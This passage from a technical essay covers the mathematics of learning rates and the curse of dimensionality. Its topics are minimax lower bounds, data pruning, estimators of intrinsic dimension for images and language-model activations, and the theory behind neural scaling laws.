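The error rate now falls exponentially in n, even though the distance still falls as n^(-1/d). For example, suppose γ is 0.3 in ten dimensions and every ball of that radius around a data point contains at least 0.0015% of the probability, as it would for uniform data in the wrapped unit cube. The bound on the error rate is 22% with 100,000 training points and about 0.00003% with a million, while the average distance falls by only 21%. Dimension still determines when the improvement starts, because n must be well above 1/(c γ^d), which grows exponentially with d. With 10,000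 points, the bound is 86%, which is too high to be useful.

For noisy labels, Biau and Devroye bound the excess error rate by twice the average absolute error in the estimated η. Combined with the k-neighbour rate, this gives n^(-1/(d+2)), but the bound includes estimation errors even at points where the decision is not in doubt. If the estimate is within t of η everywhere, the decision can be wrong only where η is within t of 1/2, and each wrong decision raises the probability of error by at most 2t. If η also passes through 1/2 at a steady slope, the share of points where the decision can be wrong is proportional to t, so the excess error rate is of order t² instead of t. This doubles the exponent, giving n^(-2/(d+2)) apart from logarithmic factors.

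If η is never within t₀ of 1/2, every decision is correct once the estimate is accurate to within t₀. For a Lipschitz η, this requires a gap at least 2t₀/L wide between the data points where η is above 1/2 and those where it is below. A majority vote can then use many neighbours without crossing the gap. Suppose each label in the ten-dimensional example has at least an 80% chance of being correct. With ten million training points, about 150 or more lie within 0.3 of a typical test point. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, a vote among the nearest 75 then has less than a two-in-a-million chance of picking the less likely class.

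## Does the limit bind every learner?

The previous section gave error rates for particular methods. If labels are exact and the target could be any Lipschitz function, no method can guarantee an average absolute error that falls faster than n^(-1/d). This limit comes from assuming only that the target is Lipschitz, so it applies to neural networks as much as to nearest neighbours. A target with more structure can allow a much faster rate.

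### Two functions that agree on all the data

Suppose every training label is exactly zero. The target could then be zero everywhere, but it could also be

m₀(x) = L × (distance from x to the nearest training point).

The function m₀(x), defined as L times the distance from x to the nearest training point, is zero at every training point. Its Lipschitz constant is L, because moving by t changes that distance by at most t. The data are the same whether the target is m₀ or the zero function, so any method makes the same prediction g(x) for both. The errors at x for the two targets, |g(x) − m₀(x)| and |g(x)|, sum to at least m₀(x). For at least one target, the average error is therefore at least L/2 times the average nearest-neighbour distance.

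Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, remove the factor of 1/2 by comparing m₀ with −m₀, which also fits the data. They work on a circle, but the argument is the same in any dimension. For any method, the average error on at least one of these two targets is at least L times the average distance. Copying the nearest label never has a larger error than this, so no method has a better worst case. Since no placement of n points makes the average distance smaller than order n^(-1/d), the worst-case error cannot fall faster than that.

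Other methods can still beat copying on particular data. Krieg and Ullrich describe one that finds the highest and lowest values an L-Lipschitz function through the data could take at x, and predicts the midpoint. Suppose L = 1 and the data are two points on a line, at 0 and 1, with labels 0 and 1. Only a straight line fits between them, so the midpoint rule is exact, while copying is wrong by up to 0.5. But if all the labels are zero, the midpoint rule has the same worst-case error as copying.

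The argument also applies to other classes of functions, where the test is how large a function in the class can be while equalling zero at every training point. For a convex class that contains −m whenever it contains m, this size is the smallest possible worst-case error, up to a factor of two.

### Random samples and random bumps

The function m₀ depends on where the training points fell, but in most learning problems the target exists before anyone draws the data. A proper lower bound therefore needs a target that does not depend on the sample, and the standard proof chooses one at random.

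We divide the unit cube into about 2n equal cells of side h = (2n)^(-1/d). In each cell, we place a bump whose height at x is L times the distance from x to the cell's boundary, and we toss a fair coin to decide whether it points up or down. The function is zero on all the cell boundaries, and a straight line between points in different cells has to cross these boundaries, so the function has Lipschitz constant L.

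Now draw the n training points uniformly. A training point inside a cell reveals which way the bump points, but the data contain no information about the coin toss for an empty cell. Whatever a method predicts at a point in an empty cell, its absolute error averaged over the two outcomes is at least the height of the bump there. A given cell is empty with probability (1 − 1/(2n))^n, which is at least 1/2 and tends to 0.61. The average height of a bump over its cell is L h/(2(d + 1)). Multiplying 1/2 by this height gives

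average error ≥ L × (2n)^(-1/d) / (4(d + 1)).

This error is averaged over the coin tosses, samples and test points, so at least one fixed pattern of bumps has an error this large. For every method and every n, there is therefore a Lipschitz target, fixed in advance, on which the average error is at least of order n^(-1/d). The same argument gives a lower bound of order n^(-2/d) for the squared error. The constant is crude, since in ten dimensions the lower bound is about 40 times smaller than the upper bound for copying the nearest neighbour's value.

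Letting the learner choose its training points doesn't help, because n points can occupy at most n of the 2n cells. This holds even if it picks each point after seeing the earlier labels.

The hard target changes with n, since its bumps are smaller for a million points than for a thousand. The theorem therefore limits the error a method can guarantee for the whole class, but the error on a single fixed target may fall faster.

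### When the labels are noisy

With noisy labels, one training point no longer settles which way a bump points. Suppose the target has s bounded derivatives and the noise has variance σ². A bump of width h can then have a height of order h^s at most. Telling an upward bump from a downward one takes about σ²/h^(2s) labels, and a cell of side h contains about n h^d. The two numbers are equal when h = (σ²/n)^(1/(2s+d)). At this width many of the signs are still uncertain, so the squared error is of order

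h^(2s) = (σ²/n)^(2s/(2s+d)).

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that n^(-2s/(2s+d)) is the minimax rate for noisy data. Some method achieves this rate for every function with smoothness s, and no method can guarantee a faster one. For Lipschitz functions (s = 1), averaging over k neighbours achieves it. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) explains that Stone's limit also applies when each label is yes or no, drawn with a probability that changes smoothly with x.

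Setting σ to zero in the formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong because the bumps in empty cells are still unknown. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, point out that earlier results treated the noise level as fixed and hid its effect in the constants. They prove a rate that holds at every noise level. In the simplest case, the best possible error (unsquared) is of order

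n^(-s/d) + (σ²/n)^(s/(2s+d)),

provided σ² is at most n. The two terms are equal when σ = n^(-s/d), so noise starts to dominate once it is larger than the error that would remain without it. Take a Lipschitz target with L = 1 on the unit cube and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring constants, noise takes over at about 100 training points in two dimensions, but only at about 10 billion in ten. A high-dimensional data set may therefore follow the noise-free exponent at every size that anyone can collect.

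### Neural networks have no exemption

None of these proofs uses any property of the learner. According to *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025), if smoothness is the only assumption and the smoothness class has the curse of dimensionality, no method can avoid it. Avoiding it requires another assumption about the target.

Theorems about neural networks are consistent with this. They mostly concern networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) shows that very deep ReLU networks reach the optimal rate for Lipschitz functions. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) reviews similar results for smoother functions and concludes that deep networks still suffer from the curse of dimensionality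 unless the target has further structure. So on arbitrary Lipschitz targets, a deep network's error shrinks with the same exponent as the error of an average over neighbours.

### What extra structure can do

If the target has s bounded derivatives, local polynomial fits reduce the noise-free error to order n^(-s/d), but the error still depends on the nearest-neighbour distance. *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions* proves that, for any set of training points, the smallest worst-case error is of the same order as the s-th power of a suitable average of that distance. This holds when the measure of error is less strict than the measure of smoothness.

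To offset the effect of dimension, the target's smoothness has to grow with the dimension. An exponent of 1/2 in 100 dimensions requires 50 bounded derivatives. Even infinitely many derivatives may not help at realistic sample sizes. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) cites a theorem by Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski about a class of infinitely differentiable functions. With fewer than 2^(d/2) exact function values (for even d), the best method's largest error over this class is still 1, the same as with no data. For d = 100, this threshold is about 10^15 values.

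**Few relevant directions.** Suppose a target with 100 inputs depends on only two of them. Someone who knows which two can copy the label of the training point closest in those two coordinates, and that distance shrinks as n^(-1/2). Using all 100 coordinates to find the nearest point gains little, because the distance in the two relevant coordinates is only about 14% of the full distance but shrinks just as slowly, as n^(-1/100).

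Usually nobody knows the relevant directions in advance. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) studies networks with one layer of ReLUs, trained with a penalty on the total size of the output weights. For an unrestricted target, the bound on the excess loss falls as n^(-1/(d+3)), up to a logarithmic factor. If the target depends on only d₀ unknown directions, the bound falls as n^(-1/(d₀+3)). With d = 100 and d₀ = 2, halving the bound takes about 32 times as much data, compared with about 10^31 times for an unrestricted target.

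This guarantee assumes that training finds the best network in the class. Even finding the best single unit to add is a hard optimisation problem, and Bach found no algorithm that provably solves it in polynomial time while keeping the guarantee. The data may therefore contain enough information to learn the target even if no one knows an efficient way to do so.

**Composition.** A function of many variables may consist of simpler functions applied one after another. For example, a function of four variables could have the form

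m(x) = g(u(x₁, x₂), v(x₃, x₄)),

where g, u and v each have two inputs. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, derives the rate for such functions with noisy labels. Suppose each function at stage i depends on at most t_i variables and has smoothness β_i. Then the squared error falls, up to logarithmic factors, as the slowest of the rates

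n^(-2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)).

Here β_i* is β_i multiplied by the smoothness of every later stage, counting any later smoothness above 1 as 1. The adjustment is needed because a rough later stage can magnify small errors from an earlier one. If g, u and v are Lipschitz, every stage has β_i* = 1 and t_i = 2, so the rate is n^(-1/2), the same as for a single Lipschitz function of two variables. Combining 1,000 variables in pairs through more stages gives the same exponent. Schmidt-Hieber also proves a matching lower bound, provided no stage has functions of more variables than were available at an earlier stage.

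The choice of method matters for these targets. Schmidt-Hieber considers a Lipschitz function of the sum x₁ + ... + x_d, which deep networks learn at the rate n^(-2/3), up to logarithms, in any dimension. Methods that add up wavelets, which are small localised waves, cannot do better than n^(-2/(d+2)), the rate for an arbitrary Lipschitz function. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, similarly expect deep networks to avoid a curse of dimensionality that slows shallow ones.

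The theorem requires a network in which most weights are zero, with the number of non-zero weights suited to the target. It also requires training to come close to the lowest possible error on the training data, and Schmidt-Hieber does not prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, achieves this.

If the target is a linear function w₁x₁ + ... + w_d x_d and the labels are exact, d training points give d equations for the d unknown weights. The equations have one solution if none of the points is a weighted sum of the others, which is almost surely true of random points from a density. In ten dimensions, ten examples therefore reduce the error to zero everywhere, while copying the label of the nearest of a million examples still gives a typical error of about 0.07 if the slope is 1. The bump argument fails here because a linear function that is zero at d points that meet this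 condition is zero everywhere.

If the target is linear and the data are noisy, least squares gives a squared error of about σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance. The dimension d multiplies the error instead of appearing in the exponent of n. But if the target isn't linear, the error levels off at the error of the best linear approximation.

The table compares these assumptions for noisy labels and ten variables, ignoring logarithmic factors.

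| Assumption about the target | Exponent for squared error | Data to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, otherwise arbitrary | 2/12 = 0.17 | 64 times |
| Five bounded derivatives | 10/20 = 0.50 | 4 times |
| Lipschitz functions of two variables, composed | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4 times |
| Sum of ten Lipschitz functions of one variable | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| Linear | 1 | 2 times |

The data may also lie on a low-dimensional set, in which case that set's dimension replaces d in the rates. Sharma and Kaplan therefore treat their exponent as a lower limit, and the actual exponent may be higher for targets with a simple structure.

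### Can choosing the data beat the power law?

Data pruning means collecting a large pool of examples and training only on the most useful ones, rather than on a random sample. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that pruning can make the error fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.

The theory of Sorscher and colleagues concerns a perceptron, a classifier that divides the space with a flat boundary through the origin. The inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and another perceptron labels them without noise. They rank the pool of examples by distance from an estimated boundary and call the closest ones hard. With random examples, the error falls as 1/n. If they always keep the same fraction of the hardest examples, the error at first falls exponentially with the number kept, but later returns to 1/n. The exponential fall continues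 only if they keep a smaller and smaller fraction as the pool grows. For small pools, keeping the easy examples works better.

This does not contradict the limit on placement. Suppose labels on the interval from 0 to 1 are 0 to the left of an unknown threshold and 1 to the right. With n random points, the gap that contains the threshold has an average length of about 2/n. A learner that can choose the points and always tests the middle of the remaining interval finds the threshold to within 2^(-n), so 20 points locate it to within a millionth. If the threshold is at 0.3, most of these points are close to 0.3, and the average distance from a random test point to the nearest of them is about 0.16, compared with about 0.025 for 20 random points. The chosen points cover the interval less well but locate the threshold much more precisely, and the classifier needs only the threshold to label any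 point.

A perceptron's boundary likewise depends on only d weights, so examples near the boundary give information about the labels everywhere. For an arbitrary Lipschitz target, an example in one cell gives no information about the bumps in the others. Any n selected examples leave at least half of the 2n cells empty, so selection cannot improve the exponent.

An arbitrary boundary between two classes is an intermediate case. In d dimensions, it passes through about h^(-(d-1)) cells of side h. If the labels are exact and all n examples lie near the boundary, h can shrink roughly as n^(-1/(d-1)) instead of n^(-1/d). Halving the error rate in ten dimensions then takes about 500 times as many examples, rather than about 1,000 times as many.

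The size of the pool still matters. In the threshold example, suppose the pool contains a million random points. Keeping only the two on either side of the threshold gives the same error as using all of them, about one in two million on average, but finding those two requires collecting the million first. Selecting examples and then training on them is itself a method of learning from the whole pool, so unless the ranking uses outside information, every lower bound applies with n equal to the size of the pool. Pruning can still save labels or computation.

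In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) calculates this trade-off for linear classifiers trained with squared loss on exact labels. With a pool of P examples in d dimensions, training on everything gives an error of order √(d/P). Training on only the 2d hardest examples gives an error of order d/P, which is the best possible rate. For d = 40 and a pool of four million, those 2d examples number 80, √(d/P) is about 0.003, and d/P is 0.00001. The result assumes the examples are ranked using the true boundary. Part of the gain comes from correcting a weakness of squared loss, since the unpruned perceptron of Sorscher and colleagues already achieves the faster rate. In both analyses, the error is still a power law in the size of the pool.

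Real rankings are imperfect. In the perceptron theory, if the estimated boundary is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the threshold rises to 46%. The error then returns to a power law, even as a function of the number of examples kept. Sorscher and colleagues observed this on photographs of house numbers when the network that ranked the examples had trained for only 4 passes through the data, but not after 40 passes.

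They also tested pruning on image classifiers. On three standard collections, over the range they tested, the error fell faster as selected examples were added than under the power law for random examples. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they could discard only about 20% of the images without raising the error, and most of the ranking methods they compared did poorly. Pruning also made the classes less balanced, which they had to correct.

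Later studies cast more doubt on extreme pruning. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) finds that methods that score each example separately perform much worse when they keep about 30% of the data or less. It concludes that these methods cannot beat the power law, since beating it requires keeping ever smaller fractions of the data. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) reports that methods that work well when most of the data is removed tend to do badly when little is removed, and vice versa.

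When some labels are wrong, discarding hard examples can be better than keeping them. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) studies a classifier that trains on all the examples and then discards those it gets wrong. Many of these are likely to be mislabelled, so discarding them reduces the effect of the noise, whereas a rule that favours hard examples could keep them.

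## Which dimension counts, and how is it measured?

The d in n^(-1/d) is the intrinsic dimension, the dimension of the set on which the data lie. Researchers estimate it from the distances between data points. The standard methods work well up to about 20 dimensions and become unreliable above that. For language models, published estimates range from about 5 to more than 90, depending on the texts used and the part of the network measured.

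### Why the number of coordinates drops out

The ball-mass proof of the rate assumes only that a ball of radius r around a data point has probability at least c r^d. The covering proof assumes only that about r^(-d) cells of diameter r contain all the data. The lower bound for carefully placed training points also holds if every ball of radius r has probability at most C r^d, because n such balls then have total probability at most n C r^d. In each case d is the exponent that relates a radius to a probability or a number of cells, and the dimension of the surrounding space doesn't matter. Only the packing proof depends on the number of coordinates, because it measures volume in the full space.

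This gives a definition of dimension that needs no coordinates. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use the pointwise dimension at x, which is the limit of

log(probability of the ball of radius r around x) / log r

as r shrinks to zero. If the probability is c r^d, the limit is d.

A wire of length 10 bent through a space with 100 coordinates has d = 1, because a small ball of radius r centred on the wire contains a length of about 2r, so its probability is about 2r/10, which is proportional to r. With 1,000 random points on the wire, the average nearest-neighbour distance is about 10/(2 × 1,000) = 0.005. Reznikov and Saff prove that the covering radius for a curve of length ℓ is close to (ℓ/2) × (log n)/n for large n, however many coordinates the space has. Here that is about 0.035.

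The dimension also need not be a whole number. For the Cantor set from the section on general distributions, it is log 2 / log 3, about 0.63. Because of the set's gaps, the probability of a ball of radius r, divided by r^d, keeps fluctuating as r shrinks at almost every point. Reznikov and Saff therefore prove only that the covering radius lies between two constant multiples of (log n / n)^1.58, without determining a single constant.

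Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tested whether neural networks are also unaffected by the number of coordinates. They used an image generator that turns 128 random inputs into a picture of a dog. Fixing some inputs at zero caps the intrinsic dimension at the number left free. They trained classifiers to tell two breeds apart. Raising the number of free inputs from 16 to 128 increased the number of examples needed to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with all 128 inputs free, made almost no difference.

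### Estimating the dimension from two neighbours

The most common estimator of intrinsic dimension uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017), and it takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose the density is constant out to the second neighbour. Given r₂, exactly one other data point lies inside the ball of radius r₂, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds m when this point is within r₂/m of the centre. The smaller ball has a fraction m^(-d) of the larger one's volume, so

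P(μ > m) = m^(-d).

The density has cancelled out. Taking logarithms gives

−log P(μ > m) = d × log m.

To estimate d, one computes μ for every data point and plots log μ on the horizontal axis and minus the logarithm of the share of points with a larger ratio on the vertical axis. The points should lie near a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can change the slope. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the slope was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without that 10%. For a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it was 2.01 either way.

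Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had published a maximum-likelihood version in 2004 that uses k neighbours. By the same argument, the k − 1 points closer than the k-th neighbour are spread evenly through the ball of radius r_k. For each of them, the logarithm of r_k divided by its own distance is an exponential variable with mean 1/d. Averaging these logarithms and inverting the result gives

d ≈ [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ log(r_k / r_j) ]^(-1), with j from 1 to k − 1.

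With k = 2 this uses the same ratio as the two-neighbour method. A larger k reduces random error, but the density must then be constant over a wider region.

Another way to estimate d is to plot the average nearest-neighbour distance against n on log-log axes, where the slope is −1/d. Facco and colleagues consider this approach more sensitive to uneven density than the ratio, but it measures the quantity in the theorem at the sample sizes available.

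### The estimate depends on the scale

Real data often vary a lot in a few directions and slightly in many others. Facco and colleagues simulated this with 50,000 points on a plane, to which they added tiny random displacements in 20 further directions. The estimated dimension was 2 with subsamples of about 1,000 points. It rose with larger subsamples, because neighbours were then close enough for the displacements to affect the distances between them.

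They therefore recommend repeating the measurement on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes where the estimate stays constant. For 1,032 handwritten 2s from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel digit images, they found such a range between 300 and 500 images, with an estimate of 13.4. The full set gave a higher estimate, which they attribute to noise. Denti, Doimo and colleagues change the scale by using ratios of distances to farther neighbours, which also makes the estimate less sensitive to noise (*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, 2021).

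The relevant scale for the n^(-1/d) rate is the nearest-neighbour distance. On the noisy plane, this distance falls as n^(-1/2) until it is about as small as the displacements, and more slowly afterwards. A dimension measured with 1,000 points may therefore be too low to predict the nearest-neighbour distance among a million.

### Images

The best-known estimates of dimension for images, by Pope and colleagues, are now mainly of historical interest. They applied the maximum-likelihood method to the pixels of several standard collections, searching the whole collection for each image's neighbours. They also applied it to 10,000 generated dog pictures, whose dimension cannot exceed the number of the generator's free inputs.

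| Images | Coordinates or free inputs | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 coordinates | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 coordinates | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 coordinates | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |
| Generated | 8 free inputs | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Generated | 32 free inputs | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
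| Generated | 64 free inputs | 20.0 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| Generated | 128 free inputs | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

The estimates are far below the number of pixels, and they put the collections in a plausible order. Their absolute values are much less certain. For images generated from 8 free inputs, the method can give almost 12, although the true dimension cannot exceed 8. It also gives the same estimate for 64 free inputs as for 128, so an estimate of 43 for ImageNet does not rule out a true dimension several times higher. The estimates increase with k by similar amounts for real and generated images, so the increase probably comes from the method.

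This uncertainty matters because halving the nearest-neighbour distance takes about 67 million times as much data in 26 dimensions and about 9 trillion times as much in 43.

Estimates from other methods differ even more. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 21 from maximum likelihood with k = 5, 11 from the two-neighbour method, 7 from a method based on paths between neighbours, and 96 from a variant of maximum likelihood that corrects for curvature. The two-neighbour method also produced a higher estimate for MNIST than for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes.

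More recent work usually measures the dimension of a network's internal vectors instead of pixels. *Twins* (2026) reports a two-neighbour dimension estimate of about 15 for the 768-coordinate vectors from SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

### Text

For each token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a language model outputs a vector of activations that represents the text up to that point. In 2020, Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension of these vectors in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When they took the last token's vector from each of 10,000 separate texts, the two-neighbour method gave a dimension above 90. When they used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead, it gave about 7. They concluded that one number may not describe such data well.

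The vectors in one passage share most of their context, so they cover only a small part of the space. The derivation also assumes independent draws, which these vectors are not. A model's average loss is taken over many new texts, so the dimension estimated across texts is the relevant one for the rate, although it is less reliable than the estimate from within a passage.

Later estimates are mostly lower. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) measured many models on prompts from question-answering and classification tasks and found dimensions between 5 and 38, in spaces with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. In the last layer of a larger version of GPT-2, the dimension was between about 16 and 22, depending on the task. Prompts from a single task vary less than unrestricted text, which may explain much of the difference from Sharma and Kaplan's figure.

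*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used five separate sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages for each model, with 100 words in each passage. The two-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers and were always orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates, which exceeded 3,500.

Schulte and Rügamer point out that the exact dimension of text is zero. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many texts of a given length, and a finite set has dimension zero. A network maps these texts to finitely many vectors, which also form a set of dimension zero. This is correct but, as with the corners of a cube in the section on high dimensions, it has little bearing on distances at realistic sample sizes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. Most are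 gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for a new text to have an exact match in the training set.

### Why high estimates are unreliable

The formula for P(μ > m) implies that half of all points have a ratio below 2^(1/d). In two dimensions this is 1.41, so the second neighbour is often much farther away than the first. In 20 dimensions it is 1.035, and in 100 dimensions it is 1.007. The dimension estimate is calculated from these ratios, so when they are this close to 1, a small violation of the estimator's assumptions changes the result a lot.

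Edges are one such violation, because the number of points in a ball that extends past an edge grows more slowly than r^d. Sharma and Kaplan tested both methods on artificial data with 2 to 128 dimensions and found the two-neighbour method quite reliable up to about 20. The estimates were too low for cubes of higher dimension, but reasonably accurate even near 100 dimensions for products of circles, which have no edges. Schulte and Rügamer find that the underestimate grows sharply with the true dimension.

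A dimension estimate that is too low may still describe how distances shrink as the sample grows, because at realistic sample sizes the nearest-neighbour distance in a high-dimensional cube falls faster than n^(-1/d) with the true d.

### Inputs or activations?

Estimates of dimension for the same images can differ between pixels and activations. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues estimated 13 to 26 from pixels, while Sharma and Kaplan cite an earlier estimate of about 8 from the last hidden layer of a trained classifier.

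Sharma and Kaplan argue for measuring the dimension of a network's activations, because the network needs to keep only the features that matter for its task. A classifier, for example, can ignore the background of a photograph. They use the last hidden layer, where image classifiers tend to have the lowest dimension. But the theorem about distances assumes a fixed distribution, and a network trained on more data may produce different activations for the same images. In experiments with artificial tasks, Sharma and Kaplan found that the estimated dimension rose by only about 10% from the smallest network to the largest. This suggests that network size has little effect on the estimate, but it does not test the effect of more data.

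Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection to estimates from activations. Almost every standard network layer is a Lipschitz function, meaning that it stretches distances by at most some factor L, and such a function cannot raise the pointwise dimension. It sends the ball of radius r around x into the ball of radius L r around the output. The output ball therefore has at least as much probability as the input ball, about c r^d, so the dimension after the layer is at most d. Yet in almost all studies the estimates rise over the early layers, so they cannot equal the true dimensions or all be too low by the same factor.

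To find out what affects the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer passed 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. In the early layers, the distances to the nearest neighbour and to the 64th grew by similar amounts, so their ratio moved towards 1, which raises the estimated dimension. The number of coordinates could not explain this rise, because it was 4,096 in every layer. The estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly the vectors' variance is spread over directions.

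But their theorem concerns balls of vanishing size, and a layer can raise the dimension at larger scales. If it magnifies the tiny displacements on the noisy plane a thousandfold, points that looked two-dimensional will look 22-dimensional at the same sample size. The estimates may still describe how quickly distances in a given layer shrink over the available range of n, but they do not give a fixed dimension of the data that holds at every sample size.

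### A task with no dimension to estimate

In *Symmetry without a manifold*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) study modular addition, a task for which the two-neighbour estimate does not exist. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with p hours, the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

Researchers know the exact solutions a network can use. The simplest places the numbers 0 to p − 1 at equal intervals around a circle, where adding b means rotating by b steps. Other solutions use several circles, each with its own step size, called a frequency. In every solution, a rotation can move any number's position to any other's while preserving all distances. A set of positions like this is called an orbit of a group, which here consists of the p rotations.

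Because the rotations preserve distances, every point has the same r₁ and r₂, and therefore the same ratio μ. The estimator cannot fit a slope without a spread of ratios. Modular addition is worse because, for any k, the numbers k steps ahead and k steps behind are equally far away. The two nearest distances are therefore equal, log μ is zero at every point, and the formula for the slope becomes 0/0. More data cannot help, since the orbit has only p points.

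Adding random noise of size ε to the positions makes the two distances differ by an amount proportional to ε. Every value of log μ is then proportional to ε, while the vertical positions on the plot depend only on the ranking of these values and stay the same. The slope is therefore proportional to 1/ε. Kam and colleagues confirmed this for p = 47 and compared the result with 1,500 random points from a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut.

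| Size of noise | Estimate, 47 points on one circle | Estimate, random points on a torus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 65 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 2.20 |

With all 23 possible frequencies, the estimate at the smallest noise level was about 3,000. Trained networks gave similarly meaningless results. A network with 64 hidden units and perfect test accuracy had an estimated dimension of 68, although its vectors had only 64 coordinates.

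The researchers also measured how the loss depends on the number of hidden units, h. They trained networks on half of the p² possible sums, for eight primes from 23 to 113 and fourteen widths from 8 to 128, with three runs of each. An exponential curve,

loss = floor + A e^(-ch),

explained between 98.2% and 99.5% of the variance in the logarithm of the loss. A power law with its own floor explained only 85.7% to 90.6%. At their standard training settings c averaged 0.118, so about six extra units halved the part of the loss above the floor. Under a power law, halving it would require multiplying the width by a fixed factor instead. Sharma and Kaplan's formula for network size, with an exponent of 4/d, also gives unstable answers here. The fitted power laws imply dimensions between 0.95 and 1.39, depending on p, while a task with two inputs would suggest 2.

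The rate c depended mainly on weight decay, a training penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Varying it changed c by a factor of 47, while raising p from 47 to 113 changed c by at most 10%. For p = 23, which leaves only 264 training sums, c was about 20% lower. The network width needed for 90% accuracy fell slightly as p grew, from 34 units at p = 23 to 27 at p = 113. Kam and colleagues attribute this to the larger training sets, since the number of sums grows as p².

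The widths span little more than a factor of ten, and the data cannot distinguish a plain exponential in h from an exponential in a power of h, such as h^1.5. The network also squares its hidden values, which suits this task. With ReLUs instead, the exponential still fitted better than a power law, but c differed by 61% on average between values of p. The most important limitation is that the experiment varied the width of the network, not the number of training examples, so it is more direct evidence against the geometric account of network size than against n^(-1/d).

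The estimator has this problem with any finite orbit, including measurements taken at equally spaced settings of a dial. Before trusting an estimate, Kam and colleagues suggest checking whether the ratios follow the predicted distribution and whether the estimate stays the same when the scale changes. The small sample doesn't explain the problem, since for 47 random points on a torus, as few as in the modular-addition example, the method gave an average estimate of 2.01, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

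## How was the rate turned into an explanation of neural scaling laws?

To explain why loss falls with more data, Bahri and colleagues prove a short theorem that the loss is at most of order n^(-1/d). They then go from this upper bound to a prediction without proof. The theorem's one important gap is its assumption that the network stays equally smooth as the data grow, which nobody has proved for networks in general.

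### The theorem, line by line

Bahri and colleagues consider a network with far more parameters than training points, trained until it fits every point exactly. Let F be the target (called m in earlier sections), f the function the network computes, and K_F and K_f their Lipschitz constants. The loss at a test point x is zero if f(x) = F(x), and otherwise at most K_L × |f(x) − F(x)| for some constant K_L.

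Let x₀ be the training point nearest to x, at distance R. By the triangle inequality,

|f(x) − F(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − F(x₀)| + |F(x₀) − F(x)|.

The first term is at most K_f R, because the network's output cannot change faster than K_f. The middle term is zero, because the network fits x₀ exactly. The last term is at most K_F R. The error at x is therefore at most (K_f + K_F) R, and averaging over test points and training sets gives

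average loss ≤ K_L (K_f + K_F) × E[R].

Since E[R] is of order n^(-1/d), so is the loss, as long as the three constants stay fixed.

Predicting the label of the nearest training point gives an error of at most K_F R, without the K_f term. The theorem's guarantee for a network is therefore weaker than the guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule, so the theorem cannot explain why anyone would prefer a network.

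The limit is also very loose. On a wrapped unit cube in ten dimensions, with all three constants set to 1, it is 0.87 for 1,000 training points and 0.44 for a million. But a function with Lipschitz constant 1 on this cube has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2π), or about 0.16, so predicting its average everywhere gives a smaller error than either figure. The limit drops below 0.16 only at about 23 billion points. Any explanation of measured losses therefore has to rely on the exponent, and the theorem alone doesn't show that the actual loss follows it.

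### From an upper limit to a prediction

Bahri and colleagues expand the loss in powers of the displacement from x₀ to x, assuming that f and F are smooth enough to allow this and that the loss is smallest when f = F. The loss is zero at x₀ and cannot be negative nearby, so the expansion has no constant or linear term. The first possible term is quadratic, so the typical loss is of order R², or n^(-2/d).

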